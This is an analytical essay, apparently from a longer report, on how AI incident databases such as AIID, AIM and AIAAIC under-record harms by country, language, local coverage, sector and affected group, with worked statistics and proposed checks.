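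The African figures are less reliable than they look. Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries south of the Sahara, and these get their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and Sudan, for example, are all listed at 6.37%. Even Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has a regional average in the 2025 figures. Misra and colleagues also set a minimum for their computer-access adjustment, to avoid implausibly low results in poor countries. If that minimum is too high, Africa has fewer AI users than the table assumes and the true ratios are higher.

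The amount of use could matter more than the number of users. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* found minimal use of Claude across large regions of the world, and if harm depends on the number of conversations rather than the number of people, Africa's share of the baseline might fall well below 10%. Usage data also have gaps. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tried to match three usage datasets to a panel of 141 countries, and could use 114 countries for Claude, 106 for Microsoft's measure and only 88 for ChatGPT.

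The right baseline also depends on the harm. Population, or perhaps phone ownership, is a better measure of exposure to voice-cloning fraud, because a cloned voice can defraud someone who has never heard of ChatGPT. Iradukunda notes that most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. For those records, the lower ratios at the top of the table are arguably fairer.

### Three countries with most of AIAAIC

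In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene tabulated AIAAIC's 905 incidents and found that three countries accounted for about 60% of them. The first two columns of figures below show their counts. The ratios also use approximate population shares and, in the last column, Misra and colleagues' rates of AI use.

| Country | Incidents | Share of records | Share of world population | Ratio by population | Ratio by AI users |
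|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 4.2% | 11 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.9% | 8 | 3 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 17% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 18% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4 | 2 |

Another 26 incidents had the label "USA; Global" and 21 had "Global". Counting the "USA; Global" incidents as American would raise the US share to 49.7%.

Comparing each country's share of records with its population is more useful than noting that three countries supply 60% of them. China is one of the three, yet it has only about a third of the records its population would suggest. India is more underrepresented in AIID than Africa is, despite its large English-language press, so language can't be the whole explanation.

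An upper limit on this ratio can also be calculated for poorer countries as a group. In Microsoft's 2026 figures, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South and 17.8% overall. This implies that about 69% of AI users live in the South. The United States, the UK and Canada alone make up 55% of AIAAIC's records, so the South's share can't exceed 45%. Its ratio of record share to user share is therefore at most 0.65.

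For AIID, which had no country field, Agarwal and Nene counted the organisations that deployed the systems and the websites that published the reports. These were the most frequent:

| Deployer | Incidents | Source | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 39 | The Guardian | 143 |
| Facebook | 36 | The Verge | 95 |
| Google | 28 | The New York Times | 94 |
| Unknown | 23 | The Washington Post | 71 |
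| Amazon | 21 | Wired | 69 |
| OpenAI | 20 | Vice | 54 |
| Cruise | 12 | Reuters | 53 |
| | | BBC | 53 |

Agarwal and Nene conclude that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) mostly involve systems developed by American companies. This is probably right, but their table is weak evidence for it because it counts deployers rather than developers, and the six companies it names account for only 156 of 657 incidents (24%). The list of sources is stronger evidence of skewed coverage. Agarwal and Nene describe the eight sources as American or European newspapers, but all of them publish in English and none is from continental Europe.

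### Does low AI use explain the gap?

The main objection to all this is that countries with few records may simply have few AI harms, because people there use AI less. Splitting the ratio into its parts helps to test it. Records are the product of exposure, harm rate and inclusion probability, so dividing by a good measure of exposure leaves

representation ratio = (harm rate × inclusion probability in the group) / (the world average of the same product).

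The baselines in the table already account for lower AI use, and the gap remains. For low use to explain all of it, Africa would need to have only 1.3% of the world's AI users to match its share of AIM incidents, or 4.2% to match its share of AIID incidents. This would mean that only about 1.2% or 3.8% of working-age Africans used AI. Even Misra and colleagues' average for East Africa is 6.4%. Their method has problems, but an error that large for the whole continent is hard to believe, at least for AIM.

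India is a better test because its rate of AI use is close to the world average. Misra and colleagues estimate that 14% of working-age Indians use AI, compared with 15% worldwide, yet India has about an eighth of the AIAAIC records expected on either baseline. The estimates of use are from 2024 and 2025 and many of the records are older, so slower adoption in earlier years may explain some of the shortfall, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

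A stronger version of the objection is that the harm rate is lower as well. Microsoft's data cover people who visit chatbots and similar tools, but not self-driving cars, automated welfare decisions or police use of facial recognition, and poorer countries may well have fewer of these. Agarwal and Nene's figures allow a rough check for cars. Automotive incidents made up 9.5% of AIAAIC, so removing them all would raise the share of a country with none by only about a tenth. No comparable data exist for welfare and policing systems, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

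The rate of harm per user could be higher in Africa. Iradukunda cites research in which AI models gave more unsafe answers, including advice on bombs and financial fraud, in languages with little training data, a group that includes many African languages. Misra and colleagues found that 23% of people who were online used AI in the 15 least connected economies for which they had separate estimates, compared with 20% elsewhere. People who can get online in those economies therefore seem about as exposed to AI as those elsewhere.

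### Why AIM has a lower share than AIID

Africa's share of records is 3.2 times as large in AIID as in AIM. Differences in AI use can't explain this gap, because the comparison covers the same continent and years in both. The two databases' definitions differ slightly, but the more likely cause is how they collect records.

Iradukunda points out that AIID's editors look for African cases and scan African news sites and fact-checking services. AIM takes the stories its news supplier tags as AI-related, and the OECD says it draws on "reputable international news outlets". If only a local paper in Kampala covers a story, AIID is more likely than AIM to pick it up, provided one of its editors reads that paper.

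Duplicates could account for much of the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct incidents, 42 of them African. If each African incident produces one entry in AIM, and each of the other 958 produces three because the press keeps covering it, Africa's share falls from 4.2% to 42 / 2,916, or 1.4%. The factor of three is hypothetical, but it isn't unreasonably high, given how few of AIM's entries on chatbots and self-harm were separate cases.

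Iradukunda calls the gap structural and says it isn't a failure of the databases, since they can only record what becomes public. This is partly right, but the databases' methods must matter too, because two trackers' figures differ threefold even though they work from the same public record. AIID's figure isn't necessarily the more accurate one. A deliberate search can inflate a region's share as well as correct it, as the cluster of cases from Kosovo showed.

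### Which languages the trackers read

All of AIID's reports were in English until August 2022, according to *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022). Since then the database has accepted reports in 133 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, and translated them by machine. That doesn't mean it has received reports in all of them. Contributors still had to find the stories, and at launch the site itself was available only in English and Spanish.

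AIM's language coverage is less clear. The OECD's account of the method it used until November 2024 mentions only English articles, more than 150,000 a day. Its current page gives the same number without the word "English" and lists no languages, so AIM may have added other languages, or the OECD may have changed only the description. AIM does pick up some local stories. One entry from December 2026 concerns an Egyptian singer's cloned voice on a leaked song, and another concerns a Korean ministry that failed to mask personal data in parole records. But AIM's software writes its titles and summaries in English, so they don't show which language the source articles were in.

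Neither project's documentation gives the share of records based on non-English reports, and research that reuses the data doesn't give it either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes AIID, AIM and AIAAIC as relying predominantly on English-language sources but doesn't code countries. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the language of AIID and AIAAIC only as "Mixed".

Anyone can measure language coverage in AIID, because each report has a language tag and the full database is free to download. Three figures are worth computing: the share of reports in languages other than English, the share of incidents with at least one such report, and the share of incidents with no English report. The last is the one to quote, because an incident with nine English articles and one Spanish one counts toward the first two figures but would have been in the database anyway. For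 AIM, the practical method is to draw 200 entries at random and open the articles to check their language. If 10% of the entries had no English source, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

### Fewer harms or fewer reports

The representation ratio can't distinguish a low harm rate from a low inclusion probability, because it reflects only their product. Distinguishing them requires evidence in which one of the two is known or held constant.

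One way to measure missing coverage is to search one country more thoroughly for harms. If it has few records because few harms occur there, an extra month of reading its newspapers should find few more. In Kosovo, such a search found many more, so harms there had been going unrecorded. But that search happened only because one editor was curious, and editors are more likely to look closely where something already seems to be happening. A fair test would choose countries at random and spend the same number of hours on each.

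Large news archives offer another check. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to pick out articles about specific AI incidents in English and Chinese news. An English archive of 674 million articles from 2022 to 2025 yielded 80,200 incident reports, or 1.2 per 10,000 articles. An unselected archive of 8.8 million Chinese articles from 2023 yielded 1,400, or 1.6 per 10,000. Another Chinese source supplied 177,000, more than twice the English total, but this is a poor comparison because the supplier had already selected negative stories about AI.

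Chinese news therefore seems to cover AI incidents about as often as English news does, so China's low ratio in AIAAIC looks more like the result of incomplete collection than of less harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because the archives cover different years, one incident can produce many articles, and Chinese newspapers may be reporting on incidents abroad, such as a Tesla crash in California. Zhang and colleagues' software extracts the country of each event, so counting only events in China would be a much better test.

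Neither method detects harms that no newspaper covers. For those, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A survey that asks people in each country the same question, such as whether they have lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice, doesn't depend on press coverage. Surveying 2,000 people in each of two countries would usually be enough to distinguish a difference between 2% and 1% from chance. If the country with fewer records had as many victims per head, the difference in records would come from reporting.

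## Checking what prominent and national news outlets leave out

Comparing countries treats each country's press as a single source, but many events are known only in the town, courtroom or trade where they happened. A tracker that relies on prominent outlets will miss them, even in countries it appears to cover well.

### What makes a harm newsworthy

Editors have room for only a small fraction of what happens, so they choose what they expect readers to care about. They are more likely to cover a harm from AI if it is new, has an identifiable victim, involves a famous person or company, or sets two sides against each other.

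AIID's own archive shows the effect of novelty. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped its reports by topic and found that robot accidents formed a distinct cluster between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of them then fell sharply, while reports on predictive policing and later on ChatGPT multiplied. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to a shift in journalists' focus, and robots probably didn't become much safer in 2019. They attribute a dip in 2022 to limits in AIID's data collection instead.

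Reporters are more likely to cover a harm when an identifiable victim gives them someone to interview. They will cover one woman's wrongful arrest, but usually not thousands of borrowers who each paid slightly too much interest. Conflict also attracts coverage, because a lawsuit or an election campaign provides opposing quotes and a series of dates to report on.

Fame can get a story into the news even when no harm has occurred. Of 18 entries on the OECD's AIM page dated 26 and 27 November 2026, six were warnings, including one each from the Pope, JP Morgan, the Bank of Japan and Germany's financial regulator. Another entry was about a man in Nowra, a small Australian city, whom police had charged with using AI to produce child abuse material. He was a former deputy mayor, which probably helped the story get wider coverage.

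National outlets miss local events because they choose stories for readers who have never been to the place. A $2,000 fraud is news in the victim's city but rarely in the capital. A public ruling on a faulty benefits calculation may be unknown to anyone who wasn't in court. A trade newsletter may report a fault in warehouse software under the product's name, without using the term "AI".

Fraud is especially local. The AI Incident Database's February to April roundup (2026) notes that the same scam template can work across borders, but often relies on someone or something that people in one place already trust. A fake video of a regional doctor means little to a national editor who has never heard of them.

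Selecting cases by size also distorts estimates of the typical harm. Suppose a country has 100 voice-clone frauds of $2,000 each and five of $500,000 each, and its national press reports 2% of the small ones and 80% of the large ones. Records based on that coverage would contain two small frauds and four large ones, with an average loss of about $334,000. The true average is about $25,700, so the records would overstate it by a factor of about 13.

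### Evidence from disasters, attacks and protests

Nobody has a complete list of AI harms to check newspapers against. For earthquakes, storms and terrorist attacks, specialist databases come much closer.

In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 188 natural disasters and 282 attacks from three such databases, all from the first half of 2020. They searched 42 million English, Spanish and French articles for each event. Their software kept articles from within seven days of the event that contained a keyword for its type and another for its location. A language model then judged from the title and first three sentences whether each article discussed the event. In a check against human labels, 93% of the English matches were correct, and the method found 95% of the relevant articles that had passed the keyword search.

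Coverage was extremely uneven. The median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French, while the most covered event had 2,405 in English alone. Deaths were the most consistent predictor of coverage, but they explained only part of it. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines, with one recorded death, had 2,617 articles across the three languages, while Cyclone Amphan, which killed 26 people in Bangladesh, had 1,437 there.

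Events in wealthier countries also got more coverage. The team estimated that a disaster in Nigeria had to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get the same attention in US news, and a terrorist attack had to kill 21 times as many. In all three languages, attacks got more coverage when the reporting country traded heavily with the country attacked.

These results may well understate the problem. The attack database relies on media reports, so it can't include attacks that no outlet covered. Cai and colleagues also kept only attacks that caused more than ten casualties or were among the three worst in their country.

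*Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) estimates how many smaller violent events newspapers leave out. The number of events falls in a fairly regular way as the death toll rises, so the researchers used the frequency of larger events to predict how many should have had between two and ten deaths. All four newspapers they compared reported only about half the predicted number of these small events abroad. The Italian papers reported more small events at home than predicted, which the researchers attribute partly to the papers' large domestic and local news sections. The New York Times reported too few even at home. These comparisons assume that the pattern holds for small events, but they suggest that a national paper can cover minor events well if it has reporters on local news.

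The size of the gap also varies from place to place. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) cites Herkenrath and Knoll's finding that international coverage of protests depends largely on the country where they take place. A correction calculated for one country may therefore be badly wrong for a neighbouring one.

Local newspapers are not neutral either. The same paper describes a study of religious conflict in Ambon, Indonesia, in which Christian and Muslim newspapers were each more likely to blame the other group for violence. A local report is good evidence that something happened, but its account of who was responsible needs checking. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), which concerns a widely used database of political violence, also notes that different sources can produce contradictory histories of a conflict.

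I expect these effects to have the same direction for AI harms, but not the same size. Severe events, and events in rich and well-connected countries, should be overrepresented. The ratio of 21 to 1 doesn't apply, because most AI harms have no death toll and many become known only because a journalist investigated them. Biased credit scores, for example, have no equivalent of the seismometers that detect earthquakes whether or not a reporter is nearby.

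### AI risks in English-language news from six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how the press chooses which AI risks to cover. It compares outlets in the United States, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using articles from January 2022 to October 2024.

The researchers searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world, for 40 keywords such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and found 921,057 links. They kept the 178,172 links from a curated list of news outlets and could download 31,252 of them (17.5%). The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. GPT-4o then picked out articles that described an impact of AI and summarised each negative impact, which gave 36,793 negative impacts from 12,385 articles. It also sorted each one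 into one of the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. On 300 impacts that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mention each type of risk. Columns add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several.

| Risk domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
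|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety and failures | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
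| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every domain except privacy and security. But those for misinformation and human-computer interaction were weak and would not remain significant after a strict correction for running seven tests.

A bigger problem is that most of the articles from some countries came from only one or two outlets. The Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African articles, the Jerusalem Post 71% of the Israeli ones, and the Times of India and NDTV together 76% of the Indian ones. South Africa's 45% may therefore reflect the interests of one newsroom more than those of the country's press.

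American articles make up 64% of the sample, which affects how the risks rank overall. In the pooled data, socioeconomic and environmental risks come first, at 36% of articles, ahead of misuse at 33%. If each country had equal weight, each category would account for about 35%, with misuse very slightly ahead. A claim about which AI risk the world's press covers most therefore depends on how much of the sample is American.

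The high share for socioeconomic and environmental risks is surprising, because the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the same seven domains and has hardly any such incidents. Newspapers evidently do write about AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment, but often in articles about trends or forecasts, and an incident database needs a specific event. The main gap for these harms seems to arise after publication, so adding more newspapers to a tracker would do little to close it.

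Emotional dependence on chatbots belongs to human-computer interaction, which had the least coverage in all six countries. Its share of coverage is probably higher now, because the sample ends in October 2024, before most of the coverage of chatbots and self-harm that appears in AIM for 2025.

#### Political leaning

Allaham and colleagues also compared the US articles by the outlets' political leaning, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Right-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks in 26% of their articles, against 37% for left-leaning outlets. The highest figure, 40%, came from right-of-centre outlets such as Forbes and Fortune, so coverage of these risks doesn't decline steadily from left to right. Right-leaning outlets gave more space than left-leaning ones to misuse (43% against 36%) and to discrimination and toxicity (36% against 25%).

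The last result would look odd without the examples. Right-leaning outlets wrote about an image generator that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour, and about the arrest, after a false facial recognition match, of a woman who was eight months pregnant. Both sets of articles count as coverage of discrimination and toxicity. A tracker that drew on only one side of the press could therefore have a normal-looking number of discrimination cases and still miss most of what the other side calls discrimination.

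#### What the restriction to English leaves open

The sample contains no news in Hindi, Tamil, isiZulu or Afrikaans, and none from Latin America. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that they may be missing local perspectives, particularly in India and South Africa. Indian outlets' low figure for socioeconomic risks could reflect the concerns of people who read English-language news sites. Papers in other languages might give more space to, say, automated errors in food rations, but the study can't show whether they do.

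Adding languages to the same search might not be enough. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), which used GDELT to measure attention to wars, warns that GDELT systematically underrepresents local-language reporting from Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. The researchers also took 31 of the search's 40 keywords from the New York Times and the other nine from articles in AIID, so the search favours stories that describe AI the way prominent outlets do.

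### Rising counts and a steady share of AI news

News selection also changes over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives AIM's totals as about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average was therefore roughly 225 in 2024, 383 in 2025 and at least 575 in 2026. The report warns in a footnote that growth in records isn't the same as growth in actual incidents, but its main text cites the figures as evidence that AI risks are becoming recurring harms. It also states in its summary of misuse and crime that "incident numbers continue to rise rapidly".

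The OECD's February 2026 paper on trends in AIM avoids this problem by studying shares of coverage. Its 14 themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some take up a growing share, some come and go, and others are declining.

A theme's share of reports can fall while the number of reports rises. Suppose privacy had 50 of AIM's 225 monthly records in 2024 and 80 of its 575 in 2026. Its share would have dropped from 22% to 14% while its number of records rose by 60%. A theme that comes and goes is just as hard to interpret, since the harm may come in waves, or journalists may return to a constant problem whenever there is a court case or a new law.

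The OECD found that the number of incidents rose while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable, so incident coverage grew about as fast as AI coverage in general. If journalists had simply turned from product launches to harms, the share would have gone up.

The share of AI-related news events that are incidents is weak evidence about how much harm occurs. Suppose that in one year 10,000 harms occur, 1% of them are recorded as incidents, and the news contains 10,000 AI-related events. Incidents are then 100 of 10,000 events, or 1%. The next year there are 200 incidents among 20,000 events, so the share is still 1%. Harms could have doubled to 20,000 with 1% still recorded, stayed at 10,000 while newsrooms covered 2%, or quadrupled to 40,000 as editors lost interest and covered only 0.5%.

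AIM's front page now reports a falling share, but this is not reassuring either, because the denominator includes news about investment, stock prices and new models. A stock market boom could lower the share in a year when harm was rising quickly.

One proposed remedy is to measure public attention separately, so that spikes in it aren't mistaken for real changes in risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to do this by combining AIID's records with Google search trends, estimates of exposure such as miles driven by autonomous cars in California, and a model of reporting delays. This seems better than using raw counts, but people also search more when a harm is spreading, so the adjustment could remove part of a true increase.

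### A test for one harm in one place

A small search can show how much national news misses for a particular harm, which the evidence so far does not. For example, the harm could be voice-clone fraud in Indore, the Indian city in the AIID case from November 2025.

1. **Define what to count.** Mengesha and colleagues suggest a question that names the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the time frame. Here it could be: among residents of Indore who receive phone calls, how many lost money to a caller using a cloned voice in 2025? Choose a year that ended some months ago, because cases can take time to surface.
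2. **List the sources before searching.** Put Hindi city papers and the city pages of larger papers on the local list, and the national pages of newspapers and broadcasters on the other. Otherwise it is tempting to reclassify a source once you know what it contains.
3. **Search both lists equally hard.** Spend the same number of hours on each, with the same terms in each language. Include phrases such as "fake voice" or "pretended to be his nephew", since a local reporter may not mention AI. Put cases where the use of AI is uncertain in a separate column.
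4. **Match events, not articles.** Cai and colleagues could identify nearly every disaster or attack by its type, country and date. Two frauds in one city can easily share all three, so also compare the sum lost and the victim's age.
5. **Count the overlap.**

The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | In national sources | Not in national sources |
|---|---|---|
| In local sources | 7 | 33 |
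| Not in local sources | 2 | Unknown |

The two searches together found 42 cases. Nine (21%) appeared in national sources and 40 (95%) in local sources. Seven of the 40 local cases also appeared in the national press (18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 32%). So even a small search can show that national outlets miss most of the cases local papers report, though it can't give the exact share. The bottom-right cell is for the cases that neither search found, and estimating their number requires further assumptions.

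The next step is to compare the national cases with the local-only ones. If the nine national cases have a median loss of 1.2 million rupees and the 33 local-only cases have a median of 60,000, national outlets are selecting by size, and their coverage can't be used to estimate the typical loss. The same comparison can show whether the national cases more often involve a well-known victim, a named company or an arrest.

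The next step is to search AIID and AIM for all 42 cases. If a tracker has most of the nine national cases and none of the others, it probably misses the others because it has too few local sources. If it also lacks most of the nine, the problem is how it finds or accepts reports, and adding local newspapers may not help much.

Local papers often reprint agency stories, which makes the overlap look larger than local reporting alone would produce. Their archives may be incomplete or behind paywalls, and in a town without a working newspaper, an empty local list is weak evidence that nothing happened. A real test would use three or four randomly chosen places instead of Indore, plus one with a national newsroom. If the national press covers 60% of local cases in the place with the newsroom and 15% in the others, distance from journalists is a plausible explanation.

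## Finding the sectors, harms and people that trackers miss

A tracker that drew on every local paper in a country could still have little on some sectors, kinds of harm and groups of people, because some harms never become news. Others are recorded under labels that make them hard to find. Harms to workers have both problems, and one researcher has measured how well two trackers cover them.

### Labour harms in AIM

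Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and AIID on 1 August 2024 for incidents that affected workers. In AIM, Ledford filtered for US incidents since January 2023 with "workers" as the affected stakeholder, and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

But "Workers" was the only relevant label. It covers both people whose jobs AI replaces or changes and engineers who build AI under pressure from their employers. Anyone who wanted to know how often scheduling software harms shop staff would have to read all 600 entries.

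AIM classed 35% of these entries as future threats, compared with 25% in the whole database. That leaves about 390 that are not forecasts. In healthcare, 69% of the entries about workers were future threats, so a health ministry using this count would mostly be counting predictions.

The entries were also concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, where they dealt with copyright, personal data and the use of people's likenesses. Construction, food, travel and hospitality had few or no entries involving workers. The period included the Hollywood strikes, which the press covered heavily, and Ledford suspects that AIM overrepresents entertainment because it relies on news.

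A representation ratio with employment as the baseline would be a simple check. A high ratio wouldn't prove bias, though, because generative AI may threaten illustrators more than cooks. The number of jobs in which people use or compete with AI would be a better baseline where the data exist. AIM changed its classifier three months after Ledford's search, so the shares may be different now.

### Searching AIID by keyword

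AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their 3,545 news reports for seven terms, which turned up 126 incidents. Ledford then read the matching reports and kept only incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. That left 57 incidents, or 8% of the database.

The table gives each term's precision, the share of the incidents it matched that really concerned labour. The last column shows how many of the 57 incidents the term would have matched on its own.

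| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Precision | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
| Firing | 19 | 11 | 58% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% | 7% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% | 14% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |

A search for "scheduling" returned only relevant stories, all about software that assigns shifts, but would have missed 51 of the 57 incidents. A search for "compensation" also returned stories about consumer settlements and the pay practices of AI companies. The best single term, "workplace", returned well under half of the 57 incidents.

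The 57 are probably not all of AIID's labour incidents either. The counts imply that at least 28 of them turned up under only one of the seven terms, so more terms might well have added others. Ledford suggests "crowd labor".

Reading a random sample of the 595 incidents that no term matched would give an estimate of how many the search missed. If someone read 60 and found three about labour, the estimate would be about 30 missed incidents (3/60 × 595), and the keywords would have found about two thirds of the total. The 95% interval for the number missed would be wide, from about 6 to 83, because the sample is small, but reporting it would still be more informative than reporting only the 57 incidents the keywords found.

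The number also depends on what Ledford chose to include. The 57 exclude most deepfakes, as well as errors in unemployment benefits, which Ledford placed outside the workplace. A trade union might reasonably include both. The difference between 600 and 57 doesn't show that AIM covers labour ten times as well, because software labelled the 600, which include forecasts, while one researcher selected the 57 from a smaller database.

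Ledford concludes that the trackers don't describe labour harms in enough detail, or reliably enough, to support policy on protecting workers. That seems right for questions about how often these harms happen, but the 57 incidents are still useful for finding examples. They include automated firing, warehouse injuries and managers who couldn't override a system they didn't understand.

### Harms that have no date

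Even with better labels, trackers would also miss some labour harms, because wages that fall slowly and skills that people lose over several years have no date on which an incident occurred. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC and traced only three to the resources needed to train and run the systems. They point out that databases of single events are unlikely to include harms that accumulate, such as environmental damage or a decline in critical thinking.

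Trackers do include some slow harms, but their records suit these harms badly. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefits fraud. Most were from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The accusations were made from about 2005 to 2019, and the government fell over the scandal in January 2021.

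The AI Incident Database records the whole Dutch childcare benefits scandal as one entry, *Incident 101*, with six reports and a single date, 1 September 2018. The scandal became widely known that month, more than a decade after the first families were accused. Paeth and colleagues explain that a better date is hard to find because nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory parts of the system came into use. The harm also continued after the accusations stopped, because some families had lost their children to foster care.

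A database record would be more useful if it kept one row for the whole scandal but added the earliest and latest known dates of harm, the date it became public, and a low and high estimate of the number of people affected. An analyst could then spread the approximately 26,000 wrongly accused parents over 15 years, at roughly 1,700 a year, instead of placing them all in September 2018. Without those estimates, a single row gives the scandal the same weight as an offensive chatbot reply that upset one person. Giving each parent a row would make the scandal 94% of a database that otherwise has about 1,600 incidents.

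A more recent Dutch case has the same problem. The OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), an AIM entry dated 12 February 2026, describes an algorithm that had been giving inaccurate and discriminatory assessments since 2018. A chart of AIM's records by date would show those seven years of errors as an incident in 2026. Some of the victims may also be impossible to identify. The errors led the service to underestimate risks, and someone later hurt by a misjudged offender would have no reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved.

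An official investigation gave the probation case its date, and a political scandal made the benefits case famous. A slow harm seems to need something like an investigation or a scandal before it looks like an event. Countries with active auditors, courts and parliaments will therefore tend to have more slow harms on record, and a country where nobody investigates may have none. Incident records are the wrong tool for finding harms that never produce an event. For example, wage statistics would be a better place to look for a gradual fall in freelance illustrators' pay.

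### People who rarely speak in the sources

In most of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues coded, the people harmed hadn't used the AI system. Malicious use, such as impersonation and scams, contributed to 198 of the incidents. A person shown in a fake video may find out about it, but someone whose lawyer or doctor relied on a chatbot without telling them may never know. Li and colleagues expect databases to miss much of the unauthorised AI use in workplaces and universities because people hide it.

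Children depend on adults to report harms for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted a system's terms or who can seek redress. Parents, teachers and police can report what they see, such as an image on a phone or an arrest. They are less likely to notice that a child has stopped confiding in anyone except a chatbot. Relying on adults therefore affects which harms enter the records and how the records describe them.

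The people who label training data and moderate content are easy to overlook for another reason. Ledford notes that a taxonomy used in AIID has a field for a system's input data, but none for the labour that produced it. An analysis that relied on the taxonomy's fields could miss a report on moderators' psychological injuries even if the report was in the database.

A reviewer can check who speaks in a set of records by drawing 50 at random for each kind of victim and listing everyone quoted or paraphrased in their sources. Each person goes into one group: the one harmed, a relative or lawyer, the company, an official, or an outside expert. If the harmed person speaks in 30 of 50 fraud cases but in none of 50 cases involving children, the harmed child probably speaks in less than about 7% of all the child cases in the records. Reporters often have good reasons for not interviewing a child,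 but a claim about what children experience still needs evidence from children, such as a survey.

### Sectors that report in private

In finance, the records may exist but be closed to the public. For *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) searched AIID, AIAAIC and other public databases in December 2024 and found that they lacked several algorithmic trading incidents that had appeared in the news or on regulators' websites.

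General AI databases can miss trading incidents for three reasons. Financial firms report these incidents to regulators in confidence. Regulators and firms may withhold the reports to avoid a panic, protect intellectual property or keep other traders from exploiting the information. The databases also lack fields for important market data, such as how far a price moved from its normal level.

The missing incidents were already public, so confidentiality can't fully explain their absence. Either the databases' editors never found them, or the reports didn't fit the databases' definitions. Gupta and colleagues' main example suggests that definitions matter. Share prices in Japan and the United States plunged on 5 August 2024, and an official at the International Monetary Fund suggested that AI-driven trading may have played a part. An AIID editor would have to ask whether prices would have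 fallen without it, and could reasonably leave the incident out.

Gupta and colleagues don't say how many incidents they looked for, so their search shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. A stronger test would start with a list of regulators' published cases in which machine learning clearly played a part and report the share each tracker contains.

One proposed database, which only regulators could fill, would cover AI-driven trades that move a price by more than 5%, or trading volume by more than 20% from its 30-day average. It would leave out dates to protect firms. That might persuade regulators to share their data, but nobody could use the database to measure a trend, and matching its entries to AIM's would be very difficult. So far its designers have tested it only on 2,999 synthetic incidents, which can't show how often real ones occur.

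Annual reports don't fill the gap, because companies write about AI risks much more often than about their own AI failures. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) analysed the reports of 1,362 companies, 461 of them mainly in finance. A manual check of the passages labelled as incidents found only five, in four reports, that described harm AI had caused.

### Comparing a tracker with other sources

No available source is complete, so the practical approach is to compare a tracker with a source that has different blind spots. Sort both into the same categories, find the largest differences, and then look for the cause of each one. There are three main possibilities, and each has its own check:

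- **The tracker misses the harm.** Take confirmed cases from the other source and search the tracker for them.
- **The other source misses it.** Take well-documented incidents from the tracker and see whether the other source should have included them.
- **The two have different purposes.** Read the rules or instructions that its contributors follow. If these don't ask for a certain harm, its absence means very little.

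A gap can have more than one cause, and a difference in percentages alone can't show which.

### Company filings

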